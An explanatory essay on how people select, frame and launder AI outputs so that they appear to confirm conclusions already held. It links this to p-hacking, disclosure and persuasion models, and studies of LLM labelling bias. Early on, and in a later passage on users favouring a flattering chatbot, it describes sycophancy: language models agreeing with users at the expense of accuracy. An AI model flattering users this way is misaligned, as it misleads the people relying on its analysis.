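# How AI-generated analysis comes to support conclusions people already hold

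## The steps from an AI output to a conclusion

AI-generated analysis is AI output that somebody presents as a finding or judgement about the world. It can be a label on a document, a summary of a file, an estimate, a score or a full report. Officials, consultants, journalists and scientists ask for such analysis, mostly from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The presenter is the person who commissions an analysis and passes it on. The audience receives it and usually sees only what the presenter kept.

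A presenter often has a view before asking an AI for analysis. That is fine, since people who know a subject tend to have views about it. But the presenter makes several small choices between asking the question and finishing the memo, and each can tilt the result towards that view. The audience then receives a conclusion that seems to come from a machine with no stake in the matter. Some presenters do this on purpose, but it can also happen without any intent to mislead.

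### One request, from question to memo

Suppose an official wants to close an adult literacy programme. She thinks the classes cost too much and reach too few people, and she may be right. She has an evaluation from two years ago, attendance and spending figures, and forty letters from former students. She asks a chatbot for an assessment.

The official has to word the question, and she could in good faith ask either "Is this programme meeting its aims?" or "What are the main weaknesses of this programme?" But the second question will produce a list of weaknesses however good the programme is, because every programme has some. Her wording may also reveal her own view, and language models tend to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy.

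She also has to choose a configuration: the model, the exact prompt, the settings, and how to sort answers into categories. She might give the model a persona, such as "sceptical auditor". She might reasonably leave out the letters because grateful students are not a fair sample. If she asks for a score from 1 to 10, someone must decide which scores count as failure. If she decides after seeing a 5, she will probably count 5 as a failure.

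Then she makes a run, which is one complete execution of the model on the task. A second run on the same file can give a different answer, because a language model builds its text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token is drawn at random. The model computes a score z_i for every candidate token i, and the chance of drawing token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all candidates. T is a setting called the temperature. When T is high, the software draws unlikely tokens more often; when T is close to zero, it nearly always draws the top-scoring token. Each token then feeds into the computation of the next. If one run describes attendance as "modest" and another as "steady", the two texts can diverge from there and reach different verdicts.

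Lowering the temperature removes most of this variation, but not always all of it, because small rounding differences on the provider's servers can change the result when two options have nearly equal scores. It doesn't make the answer more correct or reduce prompt sensitivity. A paraphrase that a human would treat as the same question, or the same documents in another order, still changes the scores themselves. An official who gets the same answer ten times at low temperature has learned only that the answer is consistent for that particular prompt.

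When she stops running the analysis depends on the answer she gets, even though each step she takes is reasonable. Suppose the first output is favourable to the programme. This puzzles her, so she looks again and notices that she forgot to upload the spending figures. She uploads them and reruns the analysis. If the first output had been unfavourable, she would have had no reason to look again, and the figures would still be missing.

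By the end of the afternoon she has five outputs, of which two recommend closure, two are mixed and one is favourable. She keeps the two for closure because they "really engaged with the costs". This is selection pressure, in which people keep and pass on the outputs, prompts and models that give the answer they want and drop the rest. It also affects her wording and configuration, because she will reuse a prompt that produced a usable memo and send it to a colleague. Selection can happen even if nobody runs a model twice. If ten officials each ask once, and only those who like the answer forward it, their director sees a selected set of outputs.

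Next she reads what she kept. One output describes gains in reading scores and includes a warning that many students dropped out before the final test. She concludes that the evidence is weak, while a defender of the programme would conclude from the same output that the classes work. Motivated reading means interpreting or scrutinising an output differently depending on whether it supports what the reader wants to believe. Scrutiny matters as much as interpretation, and she checks unwelcome outputs line by line but skims welcome ones. This feels to her like ordinary care because surprising claims do deserve a second look, but what surprises her depends on what she already believed.

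Finally, she reports in her memo that "an AI analysis of the programme file found poor value for money". The sentence is true, but it leaves out the wording, the cut-off score and the three outputs she dropped, and it presents a view she already held on Monday as a finding made on Friday. Credibility laundering is the presentation of a conclusion reached on other grounds as the finding of a seemingly neutral system, which hides its origin. Again, she need not intend it. She may think that the chatbot confirmed her judgement, and a deputy who shortens her memo may change "an AI analysis" to "independent analysis" to save space. People who work with mathematical models in policy know this loss of context well. *What do I make of your Latinorum* (2012), a guide to auditing such models, lists checking for their rhetorical use as its first rule. It also repeats a 1998 observation by one of its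 authors that once numbers leave the discipline that produced them, people ignore the caveats and take the figures at face value.

### Plain error and machine persuasion

Two other problems can look like this one. The first is fabrication, since language models sometimes cite articles that don't exist. If nobody wanted the article to exist, this is simply an error, and a presenter with no opinion would have encountered it just as often. The second is persuasion by the AI, in which the system or its developer pushes the user towards a conclusion that the user, unlike the official, didn't already hold.

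Motive can, however, affect which of the model's errors get corrected. Suppose an output gives the dropout rate as 60 per cent when the figure in the file is 16. The model made the mistake by accident, but the official left it in because it was convenient. Had the output given 6 per cent instead, the official would have looked it up within a minute. Over many outputs, the uncorrected errors will mostly favour the official's view, even if the model's errors were evenly balanced to begin with. An auditor who finds one false figure in the memo can't tell whether motive played a part without knowing which errors the official caught.

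### The same problem in statistics

Scientists had this problem long before chatbots and described it fairly precisely, using a few terms that need defining. An estimate is a number calculated from data as a best guess at an unknown quantity, such as a four-point rise in test scores from the literacy classes. The verdict is the conclusion someone draws from the estimate, such as "the classes work". Even if the classes did nothing, chance would produce some difference between students and non-students, so researchers ask how surprising their result would be under a null hypothesis, which is normally the assumption that there is no effect.

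The p-value measures that surprise. *We're All 'P-Hacking' Now* (Aschwanden, 2019) explains it with the example of a pill for high blood pressure. The p-value is the probability of finding reductions at least as big as the measured ones if the pill had no effect. People very often misread it as the probability that the pill has no effect. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant". *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) defines a false positive as the incorrect rejection of a null hypothesis. The 0.05 threshold is meant to limit false positives to one in twenty of the cases in which there is no effect to find.

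The significance threshold limits false positives as intended only if the researcher runs one test, planned in advance. To show what happens otherwise, Simmons and his colleagues set out to find evidence for something impossible, that listening to a song makes people younger. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and asked for their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger (20.1 years against 21.5, p = 0.040). The students were real and the statistical methods were legitimate. The result came from what Simmons and his colleagues called "researcher degrees of freedom", the many decisions about data and analysis that researchers usually leave open until they have seen some results.

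They also measured the damage by simulation. They drew 15,000 random samples in which no effect existed, with 20 observations in each of two groups, and counted how often at least one of several ordinary analyses came out significant:

| What the researcher leaves open | False positives at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first look | 7.7% |
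| Whether and how to take account of gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

All of this can happen without bad faith. In roughly 30 journal articles, Simmons and colleagues found that researchers' cut-offs for "too slow" reaction times ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one helps. Simmons and colleagues blamed the ambiguity of such decisions and the researcher's desire for a result. The official's choice of a cut-off score involves the same ambiguity and the same desire.

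The name "p-hacking" came a little later than the 2011 article usually cited for it, which used the term "researcher degrees of freedom". Aschwanden traces the first use of "p-hacking" to a conference talk by Simonsohn in 2012. *P-curve* (Simonsohn, 2012), the abstract of a talk at the University of Pennsylvania that March, already proposed a way to assess whether findings "were p-hacked". *P-Curve* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014) formally introduced the word in print. It distinguished publication bias, in which scientists report only the studies that "work", from p-hacking, in which they report only the analyses that do. The idea is much older. *Psychology’s Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2017) lists methodologists who had raised it from 1957 onwards with no visible consequence, perhaps because they neither demonstrated that the problem was serious nor offered a practical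 remedy.

In the same review, Nelson and colleagues think that when a first analysis fails, researchers analyse the data again rather than give up their belief. On this view, researchers have comparatively few unpublished failed studies, contrary to the traditional picture, but a great many unreported failed analyses of studies they did publish. The claim carries over fairly well to chatbots, since an official who dislikes a chatbot's answer is more likely to rephrase the question than to abandon the memo.

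In *The garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken (2013) regretted the spread of the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because they suggest a researcher who consciously tries one analysis after another. Researchers who know that they ran a single analysis then wrongly conclude that they are safe. A researcher who fixes the analytic choices φ before seeing the data y computes the test T(y; φ). One who goes fishing computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken argued that most researchers instead compute T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data, so that different data would have led them to a different and equally reasonable test. The one-in-twenty guarantee fails here too, because it depends on what the researcher would have done with other data.

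Most of Gelman and Loken's examples involve sensible people. In a study of arm size and political attitudes, the result was not significant among American subjects when the researchers used the full questionnaire. After they noticed that two items were unreliable in the United States and removed them, the result became significant. They disclosed the removal and gave a decent reason for it. Gelman and Loken accept that the decision may make perfect sense, but it still depended on the data. The same is true of the official's decision to go back for the missing spending figures, even though she could truthfully say that she used only one complete run.

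Gelman and Loken add a limit that also applies to her. Multiplicity does little harm where real differences are large and measurement is good, so the danger lies in close cases. If the literacy programme is a plain disaster, nearly every wording and every run will show this, leaving few conflicting outputs to select from.

The psychologists have largely accepted the point about intent. Simmons told Aschwanden that "hacking" sounds worse than they intended, and that he still does it himself whenever he doesn't preregister a study (commit to an analysis plan in advance). Nelson defended the word on the grounds that "garden of forking paths" doesn't work as a verb.

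"Mathwashing" describes how a convenient result, such as one produced by p-hacking or forking paths, acquires authority. Writers on algorithms usually credit the word to the data scientist Fred Benenson. In *Handwashing and mathwashing*, an essay on the British government's use of epidemic models, Rycroft-Smith and Macey (2020) define it as appealing to mathematical authority to lend credibility to an argument or justify a course of action. They also warned against making the model a scapegoat if things went badly. An episode at Facebook shows the appeal of mathwashing. The company handed its list of trending topics to an algorithm after human editors said it had encouraged them to keep out certain conservative news sites, which Facebook denied. Fortune (2016) presumed that the company hoped for an easier defence, since people see code as more objective than human beings.

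The effect of misuse is harder to measure for a chatbot's assessment than for a p-value. A p-value has a known error rate when researchers use it properly, so others can calculate how far misuse inflates it. There is no agreed figure for how often a chatbot would call a good programme "poor value for money", even if an official asked once, neutrally, and kept the answer.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps between an AI output and a conclusion. Theory can show how much an output is worth as evidence if it was selected in a particular way, but not how often presenters select that way. Controlled tests of AI systems measure how much answers change when only the wording or the configuration changes. They show what a motivated presenter could obtain, which may be more than presenters do obtain. Experiments on people can isolate the effect of motive, but usually with low stakes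 and artificial cases. Records of real use involve real stakes, but they seldom include the discarded runs, and intent is mostly guesswork. Tests of countermeasures can show whether a safeguard worked under trial conditions, but are weaker evidence of how it would work against people determined to get around it.

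## Theory: what selection does to the weight of evidence

Suppose the official wants a chatbot to recommend closing the literacy programme, and each run does so with probability q. If the runs are independent, the chance that k runs in a row all disappoint her is (1 − q)^k. The chance that at least one of them recommends closure is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.05, the model recommends closure in one run out of twenty on average, and anyone who read all the output would conclude that, as a whole, it supports keeping the programme. Yet the official has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one recommendation for closure within 20 runs and a 95 per cent chance within 60. Hiring sixty consultants in turn would be impractical, but sixty chatbot runs take an afternoon by hand, or a few minutes with a short script.

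Normally, neither she nor her director will know q. The m-value, a statistical measure of how common a result is among the defensible analyses of the same data, is an attempt to estimate something close to q.

### What a reported "yes" is worth

The director's trust in the memo should depend on the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. His odds on the claim after seeing the evidence should be his earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change his odds.

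Suppose a model says "yes, this programme is failing" 80 per cent of the time when the programme is failing and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. One run, which the official would have reported whatever it said, has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. But if she makes k independent runs and reports a "yes" whenever she has one, the ratio becomes

(1 − 0.2^k) / (1 − 0.8^k)

| Runs made, one "yes" reported | Chance of a "yes" if the claim is true | Chance of a "yes" if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim, starting from 50% |
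|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4.00 | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2.67 | 73% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 67% | 1.49 | 60% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 89% | 1.12 | 53% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 99% | 1.01 | 50% |

The "yes" can be worded identically in every row. The evidence gets weaker because she would have found a "yes" almost as easily if the programme were fine.

Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the programme is failing by 4 and each "no" divides them by 4, so one "yes" and four discarded "no"s have a combined ratio of 1/64. A director who started at 50 per cent and saw all five outputs should put the chance that the programme is failing at under 2 per cent. If he saw only the "yes" and took it for a single run, he would put it at 80 per cent. If an official gets a "no", tries once more and gets a "yes", the two answers cancel and the odds are back where they started.

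The possibility of selection also weakens evidence from honest presenters. Suppose the director thinks it equally likely that an official made one run or picked from twenty. A "yes" then has a ratio of about 1.5, even if the official made only one run.

### Runs that make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that runs err independently, but repeated runs of one prompt usually don't, because they share the model, the wording and the documents. If the model recommends closure because it misread a spending table, it will probably misread the table again. In the extreme case all the runs are identical, so she has nothing to select from and the ratio stays at 4 however many runs she makes.

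Most cases fall between identical runs and fully independent ones. Suppose that all runs give the same answer on 80 per cent of questions and vary independently on the other 20 per cent. The best of 20 runs then has a ratio of about 2.35, and more runs cannot push it below 2.33. Partial dependence also explains why choosing between two related outcomes and their average gave only 9.5 per cent false positives in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, where three independent chances would have given 14.3 per cent.

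Changing the prompt or the model brings the problem back, because a new configuration can make different mistakes. If the official tries five prompts whose errors are unrelated, with one run each, the figure is 1.49 again. Real prompts and models probably share some errors, since developers train their models on much of the same text, so the true figure is probably higher. But the director learns more by asking how many configurations the official tried than how many runs she made. A memo that reports ten identical runs looks careful, but she may have tried nine other prompts first.

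### Why a sceptical audience is not enough

A natural reply is that the director should assume the worst about anything the official leaves out. In 1981, two economists worked out what would happen if he did.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside. He can't lie, because the buyer can count them later, but he can be vague. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". He gains nothing by being vague, so he states the true number, even when it is low.

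*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but not misreport them. In equilibrium (where neither side would gain by acting differently), the buyer treats whatever is missing as unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. The paper also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N items. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k best, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

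If the director knows that the official has five outputs and she attaches only two, he assumes that the other three hurt her case. She expects this, so she attaches all five. Even if he only has time to read two, he can correct for the fact that she chose them.

But the director has to know that there were five. Milgrom acknowledged that his main model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested treating N as a random number that nobody can check, but did not explore that case, which is the normal one with a chatbot. A buyer can open the box and count the apples, but the director can't count conversations that the official deleted or held on her own phone. If she shows him one output and says that she made one run, he can't tell whether she made more.

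Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, show that hidden experiments do not harm a presenter's credibility if the audience knows the maximum number she could have run, because she can use up her whole allowance and show every result. If the director knows that she had five paid runs, she can satisfy him with five outputs. The spare ones can be on any subject, since they only have to account for the allowance. A known maximum is hard to establish when runs cost almost nothing and anyone can open another account.

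A department could instead make the official show everything that came before the output she cites. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, imposed a similar requirement on a presenter who can prove each result but can't prove that she has shown them all. The presenter's long series of private experiments then reduces to the choice of a single test. An official who cites her fifth run would have to attach the first four, although she could still hide the sixth. The department would also need a log that she can't edit.

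Legal duties to report results are only partly effective. Of 4,209 clinical trials due to report results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, only 40.9 per cent met the one-year deadline, according to a count cited by Dai and colleagues. Sponsors, patients and a regulator were expecting those results, but no such groups are expecting to see an official's chat history.

### Choosing the test

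Even if the official makes a single run, discloses her prompt and attaches the full output, she can tilt the result by her choice of prompt.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must report its full outcome. The judge acquits everyone if he orders no investigation, and convicts 30 per cent of defendants if he orders one that always reveals the truth.

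He does better with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, so the chance of guilt after an incriminating result is 30/60, or one half. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and in the model she convicts. The conviction rate is 60 per cent, although nobody lied and the judge knew that the prosecutor had designed the investigation to get convictions.

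Bayes's rule (the rule for updating odds used above) requires only that the judge's beliefs after the test average out to her belief before it. Here she ends up 50 per cent sure of guilt in 60 cases and zero per cent sure in 40, which averages to 30 per cent. The prosecutor makes the acquittals certain, which does him no harm, and makes the convictions only just convincing enough. The investigation is also useless to the judge, because she is right 70 times out of 100 either way. Without it she would acquit everyone, and with it she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones.

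The official can do the same with a prompt. Asking "What are the main weaknesses of this programme?" and setting a low cut-off for failure will flag every failing programme and a good share of the sound ones. Suppose 30 programmes in 100 are failing, and the director closes any that is at least as likely as not to be failing. A prompt with the prosecutor's error rates would lead the director to close 60. The director can still trust favourable results, because a programme that passes such a strict test is almost certainly fine.

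The director is in a worse position than the judge in the prosecutor comparison, because the judge knows the test's error rates and the director doesn't know those of a chatbot prompt. Suppose he assumes the 80 and 20 per cent from the earlier example, but the official's leading question produces a "yes" for 98 per cent of failing programmes and 70 per cent of sound ones. A "yes" is then only 1.4 times as likely for a failing programme as for a sound one, not 4 times. He should raise his probability that the programme is failing from 30 to 37.5 per cent and keep it open. Instead he raises it to 63 per cent and closes it. The official may not know the error rates either, unless she tried the prompt beforehand, in which case she does have hidden runs.

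Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that there are no hidden runs. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) allows them. In one of its examples, a seller acts as a motivated chatbot user would, repeating one test as often as she can and showing a single positive result if she gets one. The product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the customer buys only if at least 75 per cent sure that it is good. The customer doesn't know how many tests the seller ran, but knows the probability of each number. If the seller runs a single test, it can pass up to a third of bad products and still persuade the customer. If she runs five on average, it can pass only about 9 per cent. A positive result from this stricter test would justify 92 per cent confidence if the seller had run it only once, but the customer allows for selection and is only 75 per cent sure.

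A rational audience that has a fair idea of how much selection goes on demands better evidence, and on average it isn't fooled. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the presenter loses from this. Arieli and Stewart find that under fairly general conditions she can do as well as if she had committed to showing everything. Dai and colleagues find that she often can't when she starts with a public test and can then run private ones. If the first test leaves the director half convinced, she is tempted to run a decisive second test and mention it only if it helps. He knows this, so he discounts what she shows him. If he has very little idea how many tests she could run, no equilibrium gives her the full benefit of committing. The prosecutor is an exception, because further evidence can't help him once the judge is willing to convict.

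The two papers disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what the audience may believe when it sees evidence it didn't expect. Dai and colleagues require the audience to accept conclusive proof whenever somebody produces it. Arieli and Stewart's main result doesn't restrict what the audience believes after a surprise, so suspicion can deter the presenter from showing unexpected evidence. This difference probably matters less for chatbots, whose output almost never proves anything. Both papers also assume that the tests err independently, which, as noted above, is a poor description of one prompt run many times.

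The director can improve his position by insisting on detailed results. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) shows that dividing an experiment's possible outcomes more finely never makes the audience worse off, and that an audience that can't design the experiment should, if possible, accept only the most detailed version. The director should therefore reject a bare "failing" and ask for scores on each aim of the programme, with the passages in the file that support them.

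### Choosing the explanation

Full disclosure doesn't help much if the argument is about what the evidence means. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who only interpret data that everyone already has. The paper calls an interpretation a "model", meaning a rule that gives the probability of the data in each state of the world.

Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded, but the same reasoning applies to the literacy classes with the outcomes reversed. Suppose the classes met their attendance target in the first two terms and missed it in the last three, and the director wants to know how likely a miss is next term. He has no idea of the underlying miss rate θ, so he treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If one rate governs all five terms, he should put the probability of a miss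 at 4/7, or 57 per cent. The official tells him that the classes moved to a worse building after the second term, so only the last three terms count. If so, the probability is 4/5, or 80 per cent.

In the model, the director accepts whichever interpretation makes the known data more probable given what he believed beforehand. For a single rate, that probability is the integral of (1 − θ)²θ³ from 0 to 1, which is 1/60, or 1.7 per cent. For the official's story about the building, it is the integral of (1 − θ)² times the integral of θ³, which is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3 per cent. Her story makes the data five times more probable, so he adopts it. It fits better even if the building made no difference, because she chose the break after seeing where the misses began.

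Persuasion of this kind is limited because an interpretation that fits the data well makes the data unsurprising, and unsurprising data shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody can use one successful free throw to show that a player is the next LeBron James. Successful free throws are common and players like James are very rare, so the claim that one free throw indicates such a player fits badly with what people know. But more data doesn't necessarily protect the audience, because a longer record gives a persuader more points at which to claim that things changed.

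The model assumes a rather naive audience that can't think up its own interpretations, doesn't discount those from an interested party, and ignores how many the persuader could have tried. Directors are often less naive than this. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold qualitatively when the audience is more sceptical of biased persuaders, or when it averages over interpretations instead of picking the best one.

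The persuader has to come up with the interpretation, which used to take some skill. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computing resources needed to produce a persuasive message, "natural or artificial", as a key part of the difficulty of persuasion. With a chatbot, producing one takes little effort. The official can ask for twenty explanations of the fall in attendance and keep the one that best fits both the figures and her view. She can also ask for a separate memo for each committee member, and in the model, persuaders do better with private, tailored messages than with one public message.

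If a defender of the programme has a chatbot too, the committee will hear both sides. This does not solve the problem in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, because competition pushes both sides towards explanations that fit the data too well. Everything then seems roughly as expected, and the committee members stay close to what they believed before. For a member who already wanted closure, the AI analysis only adds a well-fitting explanation for that view.

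### Selection when nobody cheats

The formula 1 − (1 − q)^k also applies when the k runs belong to different people. If sixty people each ask a chatbot about the programme once, and each would post the answer only if it was striking, then a striking answer that the model gives one time in twenty has a 95 per cent chance of being posted by at least one of them, even though everyone who posts reports their run accurately.

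Readers may mistake several such posts for independent confirmation. Suppose the model says "yes" 80 per cent of the time when a claim is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. Five strangers have each posted a "yes", and nobody posts a "no" because it seems uninteresting. If the claim is true, it would take about six people asking to produce five posts. If it is false, it would take about 25. A reader who knew how many people had asked could easily tell these cases apart, but the posts don't include that number.

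The same thing happens with estimates. Milgrom describes the winner's curse in auctions for oil rights, in which every bidder's estimate of the oil is unbiased but the winner tends to be someone who overestimated. Suppose a chatbot's scores out of ten follow a bell curve centered on the true value, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of five scores will on average be about 1.2 points too high, and the highest of twenty about 1.9. A newsletter that reprints only the most dramatic score its readers send in will mislead people even though the scores are right on average.

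Interpretations also spread by selection. In a later working paper on social learning, Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider people who exchange explanations without trying to persuade each other. Each person adopts whichever explanation in their network best fits the data, given what they already believe. In many kinds of network, talking moves people's beliefs back toward where they started.

Users also select among models. Suppose a user whose opinions are right half the time can choose between two chatbots. The accurate one agrees with him 80 per cent of the time when he is right and 20 per cent when he is wrong. The flattering one agrees 95 per cent of the time when he is right and 70 per cent when he is wrong. He starts with no preference, but whenever a chatbot disagrees with him, he finds it a bit unhelpful and asks the other one his next question. He leaves the accurate chatbot after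 half of the questions he asks it and the flattering one after 17.5 per cent, so in the long run he asks the flattering one about 74 per cent of his questions. Although he never reruns a question or hides an answer, agreement from whichever chatbot he is using has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with 4 if he used only the accurate one.

Theory can't show how often any of this happens. The examples use invented figures of 80 and 20 per cent and an invented user who switches after every disagreement. Putting real numbers into the formulas would require knowing how much answers change with the prompt or the model, how many attempts presenters make before they stop, and what their audiences assume about the attempts they don't see. Researchers have measured the first of these for some tasks.

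## Tests of AI as a measuring instrument: text labels, word meanings and review scores

Much of the evidence on how far an AI's answers depend on its configuration comes from social science. A researcher who wants to know whether one party's speeches are more hostile than another's needs each speech labelled as hostile or not. Student assistants used to do this, but a language model is faster and much cheaper. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on the practice and found that 85 recommended language models for it, at least under some conditions. Of those 85, 48 did not address checking the labels.

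A single label is a small piece of analysis, and few people care if one is wrong. The researcher counts the labels and compares groups, and the audience hears only about the comparison.

### How a labelling error becomes a finding

Suppose the official wants to show that the literacy programme is less popular outside the capital. She has 1,000 council speeches from the capital and 1,000 from elsewhere, and asks a chatbot to label each one as critical of the programme or not. In fact, 30 per cent of the speeches in each group are critical.

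The model flags 90 per cent of the critical speeches in both groups. It also wrongly flags some of the others, 10 per cent of them in the capital and 17 per cent elsewhere. Perhaps speakers outside the capital grumble more about buses and buildings, and the model takes this for criticism of the classes. The share of speeches it labels as critical is

(true rate × detection rate) + (1 − true rate) × (false-flag rate)

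For the capital this is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 34.0 per cent. For the rest of the country it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.17, or 38.9 per cent.

She tests the 4.9-point gap by dividing it by its standard error, the typical size of the gaps that chance alone would produce. With 36.45 per cent of all speeches flagged, the standard error is √(0.3645 × 0.6355 × 2/1000), or about 2.15 points. The ratio, called z, is about 2.3. A z above 1.96 counts as significant at the 0.05 level, so she can report that an AI analysis of 2,000 speeches found significantly more criticism outside the capital.

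The model labelled about 88 per cent of the speeches correctly, but its errors still biased the result. More speeches would make the problem worse. With 10,000 in each group and the same error rates, z would be 7.2, because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows but the bias does not.

If the model had wrongly flagged 10 per cent in both groups, both would have come out at 34 per cent, with no gap between them. Equal error rates make real differences look smaller (a true gap of 5 points would appear as 4) but don't create false ones. Error rates that differ between the groups can create false gaps, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether they differ. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95 per cent accuracy can badly bias a result in this way. With two groups of equal size, a 5 per cent error rate can produce a false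 gap of up to 10 points if every error widens the gap.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show the same thing by simulation. They invented 10,000 patients, some of whom took a new drug that raised the rate of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0 on the scale of their statistical model. A labeller that made random mistakes in 15 per cent of the patients' notes led to an estimate of 0.62. Two other labellers were nearly 94 per cent accurate. One of them mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug, which led to an estimate of 0.37, and the other mostly missed them in the remaining patients, which led to an estimate of 1.43. A drug company that could choose its labeller would have reason to pick the one that gave 0.37, because it makes the drug look safest, and could defend the choice on grounds of accuracy.

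### How often it happens

Baumann and colleagues measured the problem on 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, such as judging the stance of tweets, the ideology of British party manifestos or whether a text is humorous. For each task they used five to seven plausible prompts, taken from earlier research where possible. They ran these on 18 models, from very small ones with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) up to GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. This produced 13 million labels.

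They then drew up 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might test with such labels, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with the labels from every configuration. They counted a false positive when only the model's labels showed a significant difference, a missed effect when only the human labels did, and a reversed sign when both did but in opposite directions.

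"LLM hacking" is their name for a wrong conclusion that results from the choice of configuration, whether or not anyone intended it. Unlike p-hacking, which changes how a researcher analyses the data, LLM hacking changes the data itself. Their effects add up, and an AI agent that runs a whole analysis can make both kinds of choice.

The study reports both feasibility and risk. Feasibility is the share of hypotheses for which at least one reasonable configuration gives a particular wrong answer. Risk is the chance that a reasonable configuration picked at random gives a wrong answer. Feasibility matters when an official searches for the answer she wants, because she needs only one configuration that gives it. If she picks one sensible configuration and sticks to it, she faces only the risk.

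| Wrong conclusion | Feasible with some configuration | Risk with GPT-4o | Risk with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive, where human labels show no effect | 94.4% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Missed effect, where human labels show one | 98.1% | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Reversed sign, where human labels show an effect | 68.3% | 4.3% | 15.7% |

Somebody willing to try every configuration could therefore find support for almost any false claim. At least one configuration also gave the right answer for 99.2 per cent of the hypotheses with no effect and 96.2 per cent of those with one. The official and a defender of the programme could each find a configuration that supported their side.

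These figures include weak models that a careful reviewer might reject. With only the seven best models, false positives were feasible for 69.7 per cent of the hypotheses with no effect, and hiding a true effect was feasible for 68.1 per cent of the hypotheses with one. Those rates are still high, but a dishonest researcher restricted to these models would fail about three times in ten. If errors were independent, she would almost never fail to get a false positive, because the seven models gave one about 27 per cent of the time and she could try at least 35 combinations of model and prompt. Instead, some hypotheses give no false positive with any of these combinations, while others probably give one with most of them.

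The overall risk was 31 per cent for the best models and about 50 per cent for the smallest. With random labels it was 52.6 per cent, so the smallest models were barely better than chance. The larger models improved mostly by missing fewer effects, and were little better at avoiding false positives. The false-positive rate was between 25.7 and 32.7 per cent for all 18 models, and GPT-4o's was slightly higher than the tiny Llama model's.

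The 31 per cent is also not the share of published findings that are wrong, because that share depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. Baumann and colleagues gave equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. If a researcher uses GPT-4o and half of her hypotheses are true, then at the rates in the table about 32 per cent of her significant results would be false or have the wrong sign. If she tests long shots and only one in ten is true, the figure would be about 79 per cent.

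Even when a model found a real effect and got its direction right, it usually got the size wrong. With GPT-4o, the estimates were off by 41 per cent on average, and only 2.7 per cent of them came within 10 per cent of the figure from human labels.

### Close cases, accuracy and prompts

Errors were most common near the significance threshold. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false positive nearly 70 per cent of the time. This is only partly due to the models. The study counts a p-value of 0.06 as "no effect" and one of 0.04 as an effect, so a second team of human labellers would also have overturned many of these results. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the human result is itself an estimate, and they report that their risk figures stay largely stable when they allow for this. Gelman and Loken expected the danger to lie in close cases,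 where errors were indeed most common, but error rates also remained substantial far from the threshold, which is harder to attribute to the cutoff.

Higher labelling scores reduced the risk of wrong conclusions only somewhat. On one essay-labelling task, a model configuration scored 93 per cent on a standard accuracy measure and still led to the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. High agreement among human labellers didn't predict a low risk, so a researcher can't assume that a task is safe for a model just because people find it easy.

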